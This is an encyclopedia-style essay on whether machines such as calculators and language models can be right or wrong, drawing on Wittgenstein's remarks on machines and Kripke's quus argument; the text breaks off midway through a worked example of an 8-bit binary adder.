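# Whether a Machine Can Be Right or Wrong: Wittgenstein's Argument and Machine Intentionality

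## What it means to call an output right or wrong

Machine intentionality, a topic in the philosophy of mind and language, concerns whether a machine's states and outputs can be about something, and whether the machine can therefore be right or wrong about it. Drawing on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), some philosophers argue that a machine's outputs, taken by themselves, are neither correct nor mistaken, because a machine does whatever its construction makes it do. Saul Kripke gave the argument a sharper form in 1982. Philosophers still dispute how much follows from it. It may show only that a machine's correctness has to come from outside its mechanism, or it may show that no machine can be right or wrong at all.

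### Four senses of "wrong"

Someone keys 68 + 57 into a pocket calculator, and the display shows 5. Almost anyone would call the calculator wrong. The remark can mean at least four things:

- The device is broken: a part has failed, and the calculator no longer works as it should.
- The output departs from the specification, the document in which the maker laid down what the calculator should show.
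- The calculator was following a rule, the rule for addition, and misapplied it.
- The calculator has said something false, namely that 68 and 57 make 5.

It is easy to find cases where only some of the four charges apply. With a cheap calculator, though, all four tend to apply together, so they are easy to mistake for one.

A device can depart from its specification with no part of it broken. Randell (2020) quotes a mailing-list message in which Thomas Haigh described, from memory, how a bad value in a lookup table made Intel's Pentium processor give wrong answers. The fault was there from the start, and the circuits worked as circuits of that kind do. Software supplies purer examples. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Specification errors?*, describes a project whose specification was clear about units of measurement, but a new programmer who did not know or check used the wrong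 ones, and no test caught the mistake. The same slide describes a polar lander that went wrong even though every module worked as specified. The module for the last 40 metres assumed that a variable would be in a particular state, but a bounce of the lander's leg had left it in another. According to the slide, it is unclear whether the specification or the implementation was at fault, so the claim that a device departs from its specification is only as definite as the specification itself.

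Misapplying a rule is different from saying something false, malfunctioning or failing to meet a specification. Hon (1995), in *Going Wrong*, reserves the word "mistake" for a slip against a rule that people agree on and could have used to check the result, as when someone writes 12 × 12 = 136. Suppose a pupil adding 68 and 57 on paper forgets to carry the 1, then miscounts 6 + 5 as 12, and gets 125. She has misapplied the rule twice, even though her answer is true, she hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody has written a specification for her to meet.

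A claim can be false even when no one has misapplied a rule. Hon's example is the physicist Heinrich Hertz, who concluded from experiments in 1883 that the electrical properties of cathode rays were nil or very feeble. We now take the rays to be streams of electrons. The vacuum in Hertz's tube was poor, so the rays ionised the leftover gas, which neutralised the charged plates that should have bent the rays. No agreed procedure at the time would have exposed the problem, and it was some fifteen years before another experimenter exposed it.

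A system can also misrepresent something while working properly, or malfunction while representing it correctly. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, imagines falling on the way out of her house because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Her eyes and brain are working as they should, yet an internal state of hers misrepresents the number of steps. Had arthritis caused the fall, her body would have malfunctioned, but she would have seen the steps correctly. Toribio also describes a logician, Joe, who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe's assertion is false, and he is answerable for it in a way that the victim of the illusion is not. One can ask him for his reasons and learn from them where he went wrong.

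The dispute is about whether a calculator can misapply a rule or say something false. Everyone agrees that it can break or depart from a specification somebody wrote. Hon asks whether a computer can make a mistake at all, and remarks that a person's answer immediately shows what they take its computations to be.

The calculator that shows 5 may not be defective. Suppose a joke shop orders a batch that adds normally when both numbers are below 57 and shows 5 otherwise, an operation Kripke invented and named quus. A calculator from that batch works as specified. Whether its 5 is false depends on what the "+" on its key means, and nothing said so far settles that.

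### Why the standard must be independent of the output

A standard of correctness must settle which outputs would be right and which wrong, independently of which output occurs. If the correct answer to 68 + 57 were whatever the calculator shows, 5 would be correct if it showed 5, and 125 would be correct if it showed 125. No output could be wrong, and calling one right would add nothing to saying that it occurred.

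Serious theories have failed to allow for error, though the requirement sounds trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with a "crude causal theory", on which a mental state represents that a cat is present if and only if the cause of states of that type is always the presence of a cat. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. The theory cannot count this as a mistake. Since a fox has now caused the state, cats are not its only cause, so the state must represent something like "a cat or a small fox is present", and Joan is right about that. The same reasoning applies to any other error, so on this theory no such state can ever be wrong.

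Replacing "always" with "usually" does not help much. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that our experiences of colour might all be mistaken, because objects might lack the colour properties they appear to have. Those experiences would then go wrong in the same way every time. If this is even possible, what regularly happens cannot be what makes a state correct. The Pentium is a simpler example, since a thousand chips with the same bad value agree with one another perfectly even when their answers are wrong.

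A falling stone has no standard of this kind. Galileo's law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives it, is the generalization that free-falling bodies on Earth accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. If a stone in free fall accelerated at some other rate, physicists would correct the law or look for a force they had overlooked. Toribio explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper works through a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. A law of nature is like the detective's list. If that list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, and the detective can fix it by crossing out a word. If the shopper's own list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is normally in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it.

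*Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) sets out a distinction by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between rules that tell an agent what to do and rules that say how something ought to be. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" is a rule of the second kind. A clock performs no actions and so cannot obey an instruction, but striking on time is still correct for a clock in a way that falling is not for chalk or dissolving for salt. A calculator looks more like the clock than the chalk, and the question is what makes it so.

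Some philosophers think that calling the use of a word "correct" implies an obligation. Paul Boghossian argued that if "green" means green, then "green" applies correctly only to green things, and that this immediately implies truths about how a speaker ought to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) accepts that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use but leaves open whether these conditions imply an "ought". The argument about machines requires only that some outputs would count as right and others as wrong, whether or not an obligation follows.

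### Content, and whose content it is

The standard of correctness for sentences and thoughts is truth. A sentence's truth conditions are how the world must be for it to be true. For example, "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat is on the mat and false if the cat is on the roof. On Donald Davidson's influential view, as Gauker (2025) summarises it, one gives the meaning of a sentence by stating its truth conditions, where the statement follows from a general theory of truth for the language. Truth conditions differ from truth, since a person can know what would make "There is a coin under the third cup" true without knowing whether it is true.

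In philosophy, the "intentional content" of a thought, sentence or signal is what it is about and how it represents that thing. The thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms and represents them as forming. "Intentionality" means having such content, and has little to do with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to a Latin word for aiming or stretching towards, and credits Franz Brentano with bringing it into modern philosophy in 1874. Brentano thought that only minds have intentionality.

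The sentences in a book are about things, even though the book has no mind. The usual explanation, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, is that these sentences have content only because a writer and readers interpret them. Their intentionality is therefore derived, while the writer's thought has original intentionality, which is content it has in its own right. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two because natural selection produced our supposedly original intentionality too. But the distinction gives the simplest account of the calculator. The numeral on its display, like a printed numeral, is about a number because people read it that way.

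It is also possible to conform to a rule, by producing what it requires, without following it, which means acting on it. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Someone following the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. A weaver who cannot read numerals might copy 12, 14, 16 from an old tapestry because she likes the shapes. Her work would conform to "add 2", but she would not be following the rule. If she copied the 14 badly, so that it came out as 19, she would have made a mistake in weaving but not in arithmetic. A working calculator conforms to the rule for addition, but whether it ever follows that rule is a separate question, and only something that follows a rule can misapply it.

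### Why content requires the possibility of error

A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on other days. A state that counted as correct whatever the weather would not rule out rain or snow, so it would not represent the weather as being any particular way. For this reason, philosophers commonly treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

Smoke carries information about fire, and in one sense of the word it means fire. Paul Grice, and after him Fred Dretske, stressed that this kind of meaning cannot be false, because smoke does not mean fire where there is no fire. The word "fire" can be used falsely, since anyone can shout it in a theatre that is not burning. A fuel gauge carries information as smoke does while its needle moves with the level in the tank. If the needle sticks at "full" when the tank is empty, it carries no information about the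 fuel, but drivers still say that the gauge is wrong. They are judging it by a standard that does not come from its present connection with the tank.

The principle that an expression must be capable of being false to say something holds for arithmetic if one applies it to a system of signs and not to each sign separately. "68 + 57 = 125" could not have been false, yet it appears to say something. If a device's display of 125 states the sum, that is partly because the device could have displayed 5, which would have been false. The device would not be giving answers if every possible display counted as right.

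Something can go wrong without having content. A heart can fail to pump blood, but a heart is not about anything. Tyler Burge raises a related objection to theories that explain content by biological function. He argues that failing to perform a function is a practical failure, and that it is a deep mistake to identify this with being false.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

All of this applies to calculators, but language models have made the question urgent. A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numerical weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. A program picks one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, first so that it predicts existing text well and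 then, usually, in response to human or automated feedback on its replies.

When such a system produces the sentence "The Danube flows into the Baltic", readers will call it false, because the river flows into the Black Sea. But each step of the computation followed from the weights and the program, as it would have if the last word had been different. In this respect the model is like the calculator.

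The weak claim is that nothing in a machine's workings alone makes its outputs right or wrong. A much stronger claim is that no machine can itself be right or wrong, whatever its history, training or surroundings. Writers on the subject sometimes argue for the weak claim and then write as though they had established the strong one.

The weak claim does not entail the strong one, and the dispute is about whether further argument can get from one to the other. A ten-pound note has its value because of who issued it and what people do with it, though nothing in its paper and ink alone gives it that value. A machine's standard of correctness might likewise come from outside its workings: from its designers and users, from the process that selected or trained it, from an interpreter who can make sense of what it does, or from a practice in which it takes part. A defender of the strong claim has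 to show either that none of these can supply a standard or that the standard they supply never becomes the machine's own.

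## What Wittgenstein wrote about machines and calculation

Wittgenstein never wrote out a complete argument about machines, and he did not distinguish the weak claim from the strong one. He worked in short remarks, which he revised for years and mostly left unpublished. The relevant ones are in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1956) and *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* (1980), which his editors published after his death. In most of them he is discussing something else, such as rules, reading, sensations or mathematics, and uses a machine only as an example.

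Wittgenstein trained as an engineer before he took up philosophy, and he knew machines well. Raleigh's *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* surveys the devices in his writings, including a gramophone record, a sewing machine, a pianola and a loom that weaves patterns from punched cards. These are not computers, and when Wittgenstein mentions a calculating machine, he means one with knobs.

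### The pianola and the drawing of a machine

A pianola is a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. In *Philosophical Grammar*, a text from the early 1930s, Wittgenstein uses one to test the idea that the meaning of a sign is its effect. On this view, a hole in the roll means a certain note because it makes the pianola play that note. But if the pianola were in bad condition and the roll produced hisses and bangs, the same view would imply that the holes meant hisses and bangs, and that the pianola was playing the roll correctly.

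Explaining the meaning of the holes as their effect on a pianola in good condition is circular. As Raleigh points out, we can't say what good condition is unless we already know how the pianola ought to respond to the holes. Wittgenstein makes the same point about orders. If the meaning of an order is its effect on an obedient man, we still have to explain what counts as obedience.

Wittgenstein returns to the matter in sections 193 and 194 of the *Investigations*. He observes that once we know a machine, all its future movements seem to be in it from the start. We often forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt, he says, because we use the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for one particular way of moving. We give someone the drawing and expect him to work out the movement, much as we can give someone a number by calling it the twenty-fifth in the series 1, 4, 9, 16.

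A steel crank can bend, unlike a crank in a drawing. A bent crank moves the way a crank of that shape must, and its movement is wrong only by comparison with the drawing or with something else that shows how the crank was meant to move. If we imagine that the steel already contains the correct movements, we are treating the machine as if it were the drawing.

In section 194, Wittgenstein asks when anyone would think that a machine contains its possible movements "in some mysterious way". He answers that we think this when we are doing philosophy. The possibility of a movement then looks like a shadow of the movement, more definite than any physical condition such as play between a pin and its socket. He thinks the puzzle goes away once we look at how we use the phrase "possibility of movement" when talking about a given machine.

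Interpreters disagree about which machines Wittgenstein meant. Kripke took "the machine as symbol" to be a computer program, as opposed to the physical device that runs it. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, argues that the idea comes from kinematics, the science of how the parts of a mechanism move. Its leading figure was the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, who had been chancellor of the technical university in Berlin where Wittgenstein studied from 1906 to 1908.

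Reuleaux compared a satellite with a wheel turning on an axle. A sideways force changes the satellite's path unless a second force from outside cancels it. The same force leaves the wheel turning in its circle because the axle resists, provided that all the parts are perfectly rigid. Reuleaux concluded that in an ideal machine the shapes and arrangement of the parts completely determine how they move. He devised a notation in which a formula for a mechanism shows which movements its joints permit, but which has no way to represent bending or melting.

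Gandon's evidence is good. The examples in these remarks are a pin in a socket and, in a longer version, a crank and slider. In his 1939 lectures, Wittgenstein named kinematics and called it a branch of geometry in which one always assumes that the parts are rigid. He compared machines with rules as early as May 1930, years before he met Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper laid the theoretical basis for computing.

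Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, nevertheless reads sections 193 and 194 as a response to Turing's paper. She argues that Wittgenstein first drafted them after discussions with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937. Both accounts could be partly right, since Turing's paper may have prompted Wittgenstein to rework a comparison he already had. Gandon allows that Turing influenced the *Investigations* and denies only that the machines in this passage are Turing's.

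Whether Gandon or Floyd is right makes little difference to an argument about calculators, because a circuit can depart from its diagram just as a crank can. It matters more that neither thinks Wittgenstein is attacking machines here. Gandon reads him as accepting kinematics as it stands and objecting to philosophers who treat every rule as if it worked like an ideally rigid mechanism. Floyd reads him as objecting to the idea that a rule operates by itself, apart from anything people do. On both readings, the passage uses machines to make a point about rules, so anyone who cites it to show that machines cannot be right or wrong needs a further argument to get from rules to machines.

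### Reading aloud and keeping a diary

Sections 156 to 158 of the *Investigations* are about reading, in the narrow sense of turning written words into the right sounds, with or without understanding them. In section 157, Wittgenstein imagines that we train people, or creatures of some other kind, to serve as reading machines. An untrained pupil looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. When the pupil goes on to get many more words right, the teacher says that now he can read.

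Wittgenstein thinks the question of which word a pupil read first has no answer unless somebody lays one down, for example by counting from the first run of fifty correct words. To say that the pupil can read is to say how he responds to written signs in general, and no event inside him at the first word would settle the question. But if a device turned marks into sounds as a pianola does, we could say that it began to read when certain wires connected certain parts.

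This passage implies that a single output can match the right answer by luck, and that examining that output alone will not show whether it did. Wittgenstein also says casually that a machine might read, which he would not have done if he believed that a machine's output can never be correct in any sense. But he was using "read" in a sense that leaves out understanding, so a defender of the strong claim could reply that the device conforms to the rules of pronunciation without following them.

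The argument takes its most important principle from section 258, which isn't about machines. A man decides to write "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He cannot define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation and tries to memorize its connection with the sign. Wittgenstein says that the man has no criterion for whether he uses "S" correctly the next time he writes it. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and that only means that we can't talk about "right" here. A few sections later, Wittgenstein compares a check of this kind to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

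Philosophers have argued for decades about what the diary example proves about sensations, but the argument about machines uses only its requirement that a standard be independent of the performance it judges. When the requirement is applied to a pocket calculator, "whatever seems right" has to become "whatever comes out", because presumably nothing seems right or wrong to a calculator, as things do to the man with the diary.

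### What turns a performance into a calculation

Wittgenstein discusses the calculator most directly in part V, section 2 of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he asks, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagines a machine that came into existence by accident. Someone accidentally presses its knobs, or an animal walks over it, and it gives the product of 25 and 20.

Instead of answering yes or no, Wittgenstein says it is essential to mathematics that people also use its signs "in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes. The numeral "500" belongs to mathematics because people also use it outside mathematics, when they count crates or pay wages. Without such uses there would be only a game with signs. He compares this to rearranging chairs, which is not a logical inference if the arrangements have no function in a language.

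The accidental machine could be a perfect duplicate of one in an office, with the same wheels in the same positions. If the office machine calculates and the accidental one does not, the difference cannot be in their workings. This strongly supports the weak claim. It does not support the strong claim, because the example's reasons for denying that the accidental machine calculates are that it arose by accident and that nobody uses its signs, and neither is true of the office machine. The clerk who reads "500" goes on to pay for 25 crates at 20 pounds each, so the office machine's signs have a use outside it. The remark does not settle whether the machine then calculates or only the clerk does, with its help.

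Wittgenstein makes a similar point about people in Part VI, section 34. He imagines a god who creates, in the middle of a wilderness, an exact copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes. One man in the copy is doing just what an English mathematician does when he calculates. Wittgenstein asks whether this man is calculating, and suggests that we could imagine a past and a continuation that would make us call his activity something quite different. With another past and future, the same pen strokes might have been part of an ornament, like the numerals the weaver copied from her tapestry.

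The two-minute man has a human body and brain, but he has no past in which he learned to calculate and no future in which anyone will use the result. The accidental machine also lacks such a past. The remarks that look most damaging to machines therefore concern history and use, and Wittgenstein applies the same test to a man.

Wittgenstein also describes how a standard comes about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* quotes a 1939 lecture in which he describes asking a trainee to multiply two numbers that the trainee has not multiplied before. If 90 per cent of people do it one way, we have so far found out only what people tend to do. We then adopt that result and teach it to everybody, "and now there is a right and wrong. Before there was not." He compares this to sending people across a moor to find the most natural route, and then building the road there.

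Before anyone adopts the result, each trainee's answer is like the output of a machine without a specification: it comes out one way or another, with no standard to judge it by. Once adopted, the result becomes a standard that no single performance can overturn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with pebbles. If putting two pebbles together with three others sometimes gave four, or six, we would keep 2 + 3 = 5 and decide that pebbles were no good for teaching addition. Likewise, when a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, people get rid of the calculator and keep the arithmetic.

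In the same lectures, Wittgenstein denied that agreement among people makes a mathematical statement true. He had in mind agreement in what people do when they count, sort and calculate, without which there would be no arithmetic to be right or wrong about.

### Human machines, and whether a machine could think

In some remarks, Wittgenstein reverses the comparison and treats a person as the machine. In part IV, section 20 of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he writes that if calculating looks to us like the action of a machine, the machine is the human being who calculates. In part V, section 3, he imagines a "human calculating machine" trained to read through the proofs of a logical system such as Bertrand Russell's. It nods after every correct inference, and at a mistake it shakes its head and stops. It might be "otherwise perfectly imbecile", so one can detect mistakes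 reliably with very little understanding. But the rules of Russell's system determine what counts as a mistake, and the human machine did not lay down those rules and may not grasp them.

The same reversal appears in Wittgenstein's much-discussed remark about Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate" (*Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, volume I, section 1096). Turing's 1936 paper describes an abstract device that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on a tape divided into squares, following a finite table of instructions. Turing introduced the device by comparing it with a man computing a number, and "computer" in his paper refers to a person.

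Penco (2024) reports in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* that Stuart Shanker, who reads Wittgenstein as an opponent of AI, found this remark obscure. Shanker took it to suggest a difference between following a rule mechanically and following a mechanical rule. A clerk who adds a column while thinking about lunch follows an ordinary rule mechanically. A rule is mechanical if each step is so simple that it needs no judgement, though someone might still follow it with great care. Turing broke calculation down into mechanical rules, but if Shanker is right, this does not show that a mechanism can follow them.

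Penco and Floyd think that Wittgenstein approved of how Turing had explained logical procedure, through steps that people can teach each other and check. The wording of Wittgenstein's remark fits their reading better, since Turing did present his machines as idealised human calculators and Wittgenstein appears to be saying so. On this reading, a step in the procedure could be wrong because a person working from the table of instructions could misread a line. Wittgenstein doesn't mention in the remark the different case of a metal device built to the same table.

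In sections 359 and 360 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think. He then asks whether it could be in pain, and observes that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. When his imaginary opponent insists that a machine surely cannot think, he asks whether this is an empirical statement. He answers that it is not, and that we say only of human beings, and of things like them, that they think. As Penco notes, he goes on to include dolls and ghosts.

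This remark is about when people use the word "think", and "what is like one" leaves open what else the word applies to. The question here is whether a machine can be right or wrong, which is different from whether it can think. A clock that strikes at ten past the hour is wrong in a sense that requires no thought, so proving that machines cannot think would not by itself show that they cannot be right or wrong. The argument would also need to establish that a machine that cannot think has no standard of its own.

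### The argument in numbered steps

None of these passages states the conclusion that a machine's outputs are, by themselves, neither correct nor mistaken. The closest is a remark from May 1930, which Gandon quotes from a record of Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures. We look at a machine as the expression of a rule, Wittgenstein says, but "The machine has not committed itself to anything", and the way it ought to work is our interpretation of it. Even this is about pistons, and it does not mention correct answers. The argument that philosophers discuss is therefore an assembly of several texts. A fair version of it runs as follows:

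1. What a machine does follows from its construction, its present condition and whatever acts on it, and this is as true of a machine with a bent or melted part as of a sound one.
2. A description of these workings covers sound and defective machines in the same way. It says what the machine will do, or would do, and does not sort the possible outputs into those that ought to occur and those that ought not.
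3. An output is right or wrong only if something settles which outputs would be right, independently of which one occurs.
4. So nothing in a machine's workings, taken alone, makes its outputs right or wrong.

The first step comes from section 193 of the *Investigations*, the second from section 193 and the pianola example, and the third from section 258. The fourth step is the weak claim.

The argument depends on step 2. The laws that explain the right notes of a good pianola also explain the bangs of a broken one, and they do not determine which sounds should have occurred. People sometimes present the argument as though step 1 were enough, so that an output cannot be a mistake if the machine had to produce it. But this doesn't follow. When the pupil forgets to carry the 1, her mistake presumably has causes too, and it would still be a mistake if we knew them.

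An opponent might look for a definition of "good condition" that does not mention what the pianola ought to play. The behaviour of most machines of the same type is a poor standard, because a whole production run can share a fault, as the Pentium chips did. It is more promising to say that a machine is in good condition when it does what its makers intended, or what it owes its survival or its training to. But these definitions appeal to something outside the machine's present workings, so they are compatible with step 4. Someone who rejects step 4 has to find the standard inside the machine, for instance in how it would behave in ideal circumstances. The pianola example does not refute every proposal of this sort, but it shows the difficulty they face, which is to define "ideal" without making it mean "such that the machine gives the right answers".

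Getting from the weak claim to the strong one takes three more steps:

5. What settles which outputs are right is the use that signs have in activities with a history, such as counting, measuring and paying.
6. No machine could ever take part in such activities in a way that made the standard its own.
7. So no machine can itself be right or wrong.

The accidental calculating machine, the two-minute England and the 1939 lectures all support step 5, the weak claim, though Wittgenstein offers examples and questions there rather than a general theory. None of these passages supports step 6, the strong claim. He never says that a machine could not have the right history, or that its signs could not have the right use.

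### How his interpreters read him

Nearly all interpreters who use Wittgenstein to argue against machine thought depend on something like step 6. According to Penco, Shanker objects that mechanistic and psychological theories of the mind leave no room for calculation as an activity with a right and a wrong way of doing it. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the mechanism is enough, but not to someone who agrees that it isn't and looks for the standard of correctness elsewhere. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further and argued that nobody can program what Wittgenstein called a form of life, meaning the shared activities in which people use words. His argument comes closer to supporting the strong claim, but because it concerns programming, it leaves open whether a machine could come to share in those activities in some other way.

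Xu (2016), whom Penco also discusses, replies that Shanker's criticism applies to older AI and not to more recent systems built from neural networks. This reply does not help if the argument is the one set out above. A network's outputs follow from its weights as a pianola's notes follow from its roll and hammers, and a badly trained network runs on the same arithmetic as a good one. Networks may differ from older programs in how they came to be as they are.

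According to Penco, Casey (1988) finds this argument in section 360: we may say that something thinks only if it is a human being or sufficiently like one; machines are not sufficiently like human beings; so we cannot say that machines think. Casey points out that the second premise is too weak. It describes machines as they are, but the conclusion requires that they *cannot ever* be sufficiently like human beings, which is hard to know in advance. Without that stronger premise, whether a particular machine is sufficiently like a human being remains an empirical question, and a vague one, because nobody has said how much likeness is sufficient. The same objection applies to step 6.

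To explain what the likeness would consist in, Raleigh turns to section 207 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to talk as they go about their business. If we gag one of them, his actions fall into confusion, so the sounds matter. But we can find no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do, and Wittgenstein says there is too little regularity for us to call it a language. Raleigh infers that a thinking creature must show a rich and regular pattern linking what it says to what it does. Wittgenstein nowhere says the creature must be organic. Raleigh concludes that he was at least open to the idea that a manufactured device, in the right surroundings and with the right history, might think or calculate.

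Diane Proudfoot, who has written about both Wittgenstein and Turing, holds that a machine would need the right history before anything it did could count as following a rule. The two-minute England is the best evidence for her reading. Her condition would exclude the accidental calculating machine, however well it worked. But a machine might one day meet the condition, so her reading does not go as far as the strong claim either.

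Penco goes further and counts Wittgenstein as compatible with AI. He cites the *Blue Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated to students in the early 1930s and which describes thinking as "the activity of operating with signs". A computer surely operates with signs. But Penco acknowledges that the same book treats the claim that a machine thinks as a confusion of categories, like giving a number a colour. He believes that Wittgenstein softened later, and the *Investigations* supports this. However, by the time Wittgenstein wrote about the accidental calculating machine, he also required that the signs have a use in civilian life. Penco also warns against treating artificial and human intelligence as the same thing.

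The most promising passage for the compatible reading is section 817 of the first volume on the philosophy of psychology, which Neumayer (1986) used against Dreyfus. Wittgenstein there imagines a practice in which he produces information automatically and other people treat it like information produced in the ordinary way. Neumayer suggests that robots might join our form of life in this way. If people relied on such information and corrected it, they would have a standard for judging it right or wrong. But the speaker in Wittgenstein's example is "I", a person who already has a language, and a robot that took his place would not already have one.

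## Kripke's argument that a machine's workings do not fix what it computes

The argument drawn from Wittgenstein would fail at step 4 if the machine contained a standard of correctness, perhaps in the program it runs or in what it would do if nothing interfered. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argues that neither supplies one. He presents most of the book as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and does not endorse all of it, but he did accept the part about machines. In *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), Burgess works from the transcript of a 1984 lecture in which Kripke defended that part as his own view.

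### Quus and the sceptic's question

Kripke's invented operation, quus, takes two whole numbers and gives a third:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50, and 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. (The number 57 is arbitrary, since everyone's past sums stop somewhere and we can define quus to differ from addition only beyond that point.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5, because by "+" she has always meant quus. Her past sums don't refute him, because plus and quus agree on all of them.

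The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. He wants to know what fact about a speaker makes it true that she meant plus, so that 125 accords with her past use of the sign. She might say that she was following the same function as before. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's response, "But who is to say what function this was?"

She could also reply that she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was formed from two heaps, either of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by a further method, he can reinterpret the words of that explanation in the same way.

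Whatever fact she offers has to determine the right answer in every case, including cases that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition. Kripke also required that the fact show why she is justified in answering 125, and philosophers disagree about what this requirement means. The argument about machines needs only the extensionality condition.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no such fact and that the whole idea of meaning "vanishes into thin air". Kripke found this conclusion intolerable and offered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a solution that appeals to agreement within a community.

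### How this differs from doubt about induction

The quus problem differs from the ordinary problem of induction, though the two can look alike. In ordinary induction, a person is ignorant of something she could find out. For example, someone who has tested a calculator only on small numbers cannot be sure that it will add large ones, but she can key in 68 + 57, or open the case and trace the circuit.

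Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and still says that none of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. Similarly, suppose we know the calculator's wiring completely and can therefore predict that it will show 5. We still don't know whether 5 would be a mistake, and further tests won't help, because we already know what the calculator will do.

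Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, distinguishes weak scepticism, which leaves some source of evidence open, from strong scepticism, which leaves none. He denies that Kripke's argument about computers is only the weak kind. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees with the usual reading of Kripke's book and thinks that the sceptic's challenge to the speaker's knowledge is essential to it. Her reading matters less for calculators, since nobody supposes that a calculator knows which function it computes.

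### A machine that embodies addition

The speaker might build a machine instead of describing a method in words, and declare that by "+" she means whatever operation the machine carries out. The machine's construction seems to settle its answer to 68 + 57, even if nobody ever enters the problem. Kripke replies that "machine" can refer to either a program or a physical device, and that neither settles what she means by "+".

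A program is a text, and its instructions can't settle which outputs would be right until they mean something. The sceptic can reinterpret them as he reinterpreted "count". Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, makes the point with "scan symbol", one of the basic operations of Turing's abstract machines. To "squan" a symbol is to scan it, unless the symbol is 57, in which case the answer is 5. Nothing in the written instruction shows that "scan" means scan rather than squan. A computer does run its program without interpreting it, as a pianola plays its roll, but then the physical device determines the output, and the text is no longer part of the explanation.

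A physical device is finite and accepts only so many digits, so infinitely many functions agree with addition on every input it can take but differ on larger ones. In the 1984 lecture, Kripke used multiplication as his example. Burgess defines a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product when the inputs are below some number N and zero otherwise. He sets N safely above the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so that no calculator or brain will ever handle a case where the two functions differ.

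Multiplication also has a technical advantage for Kripke, because no finite automaton (a machine with a fixed amount of memory) can multiply numbers of every length. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry 1. To multiply, it would have to store more and more as the numbers get longer. The abstract machines that can multiply numbers of any length have unlimited memory, and nobody can build one.

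Physical devices also break down. Gears slip and wires melt, and the outputs then no longer match the function we took the device to compute. The owner of a multiplying device will say that it still multiplies but is malfunctioning. Burgess regards Kripke's answer to this as the most important point in the discussion. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what anything is supposed to do. A physicist could perhaps establish that the device is malfunctioning *if we consider it as running program T*, and that it is working perfectly if we consider it as running some other program, but not which program we ought to consider. A fuse, for instance, is a wire that is supposed to melt, while a similar wire elsewhere in the same box may be supposed not to melt.

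We hardly notice this gap with an ordinary computer, because we know roughly what its designers intended and judge it by that. Kripke asks about a computer that "just fell from the sky". Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the difficulty as circular. We have to idealise a physical machine's behaviour, setting its breakdowns aside, to know what function it computes, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns unless we already know that function.

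### An adder that gives 44 for 200 + 100

The same problem arises for a machine that has not broken. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two numbers, each on eight wires, and outputs a third number on another eight. A high voltage on a wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, so eight wires together represent a binary number from 0 to 255. Each column of digits has its own small circuit, which receives the two digits in that column and the carry from the column to its right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it passes a carry to the left if at least two of them are.

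For 200 and 100, the digits are as follows:

| | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
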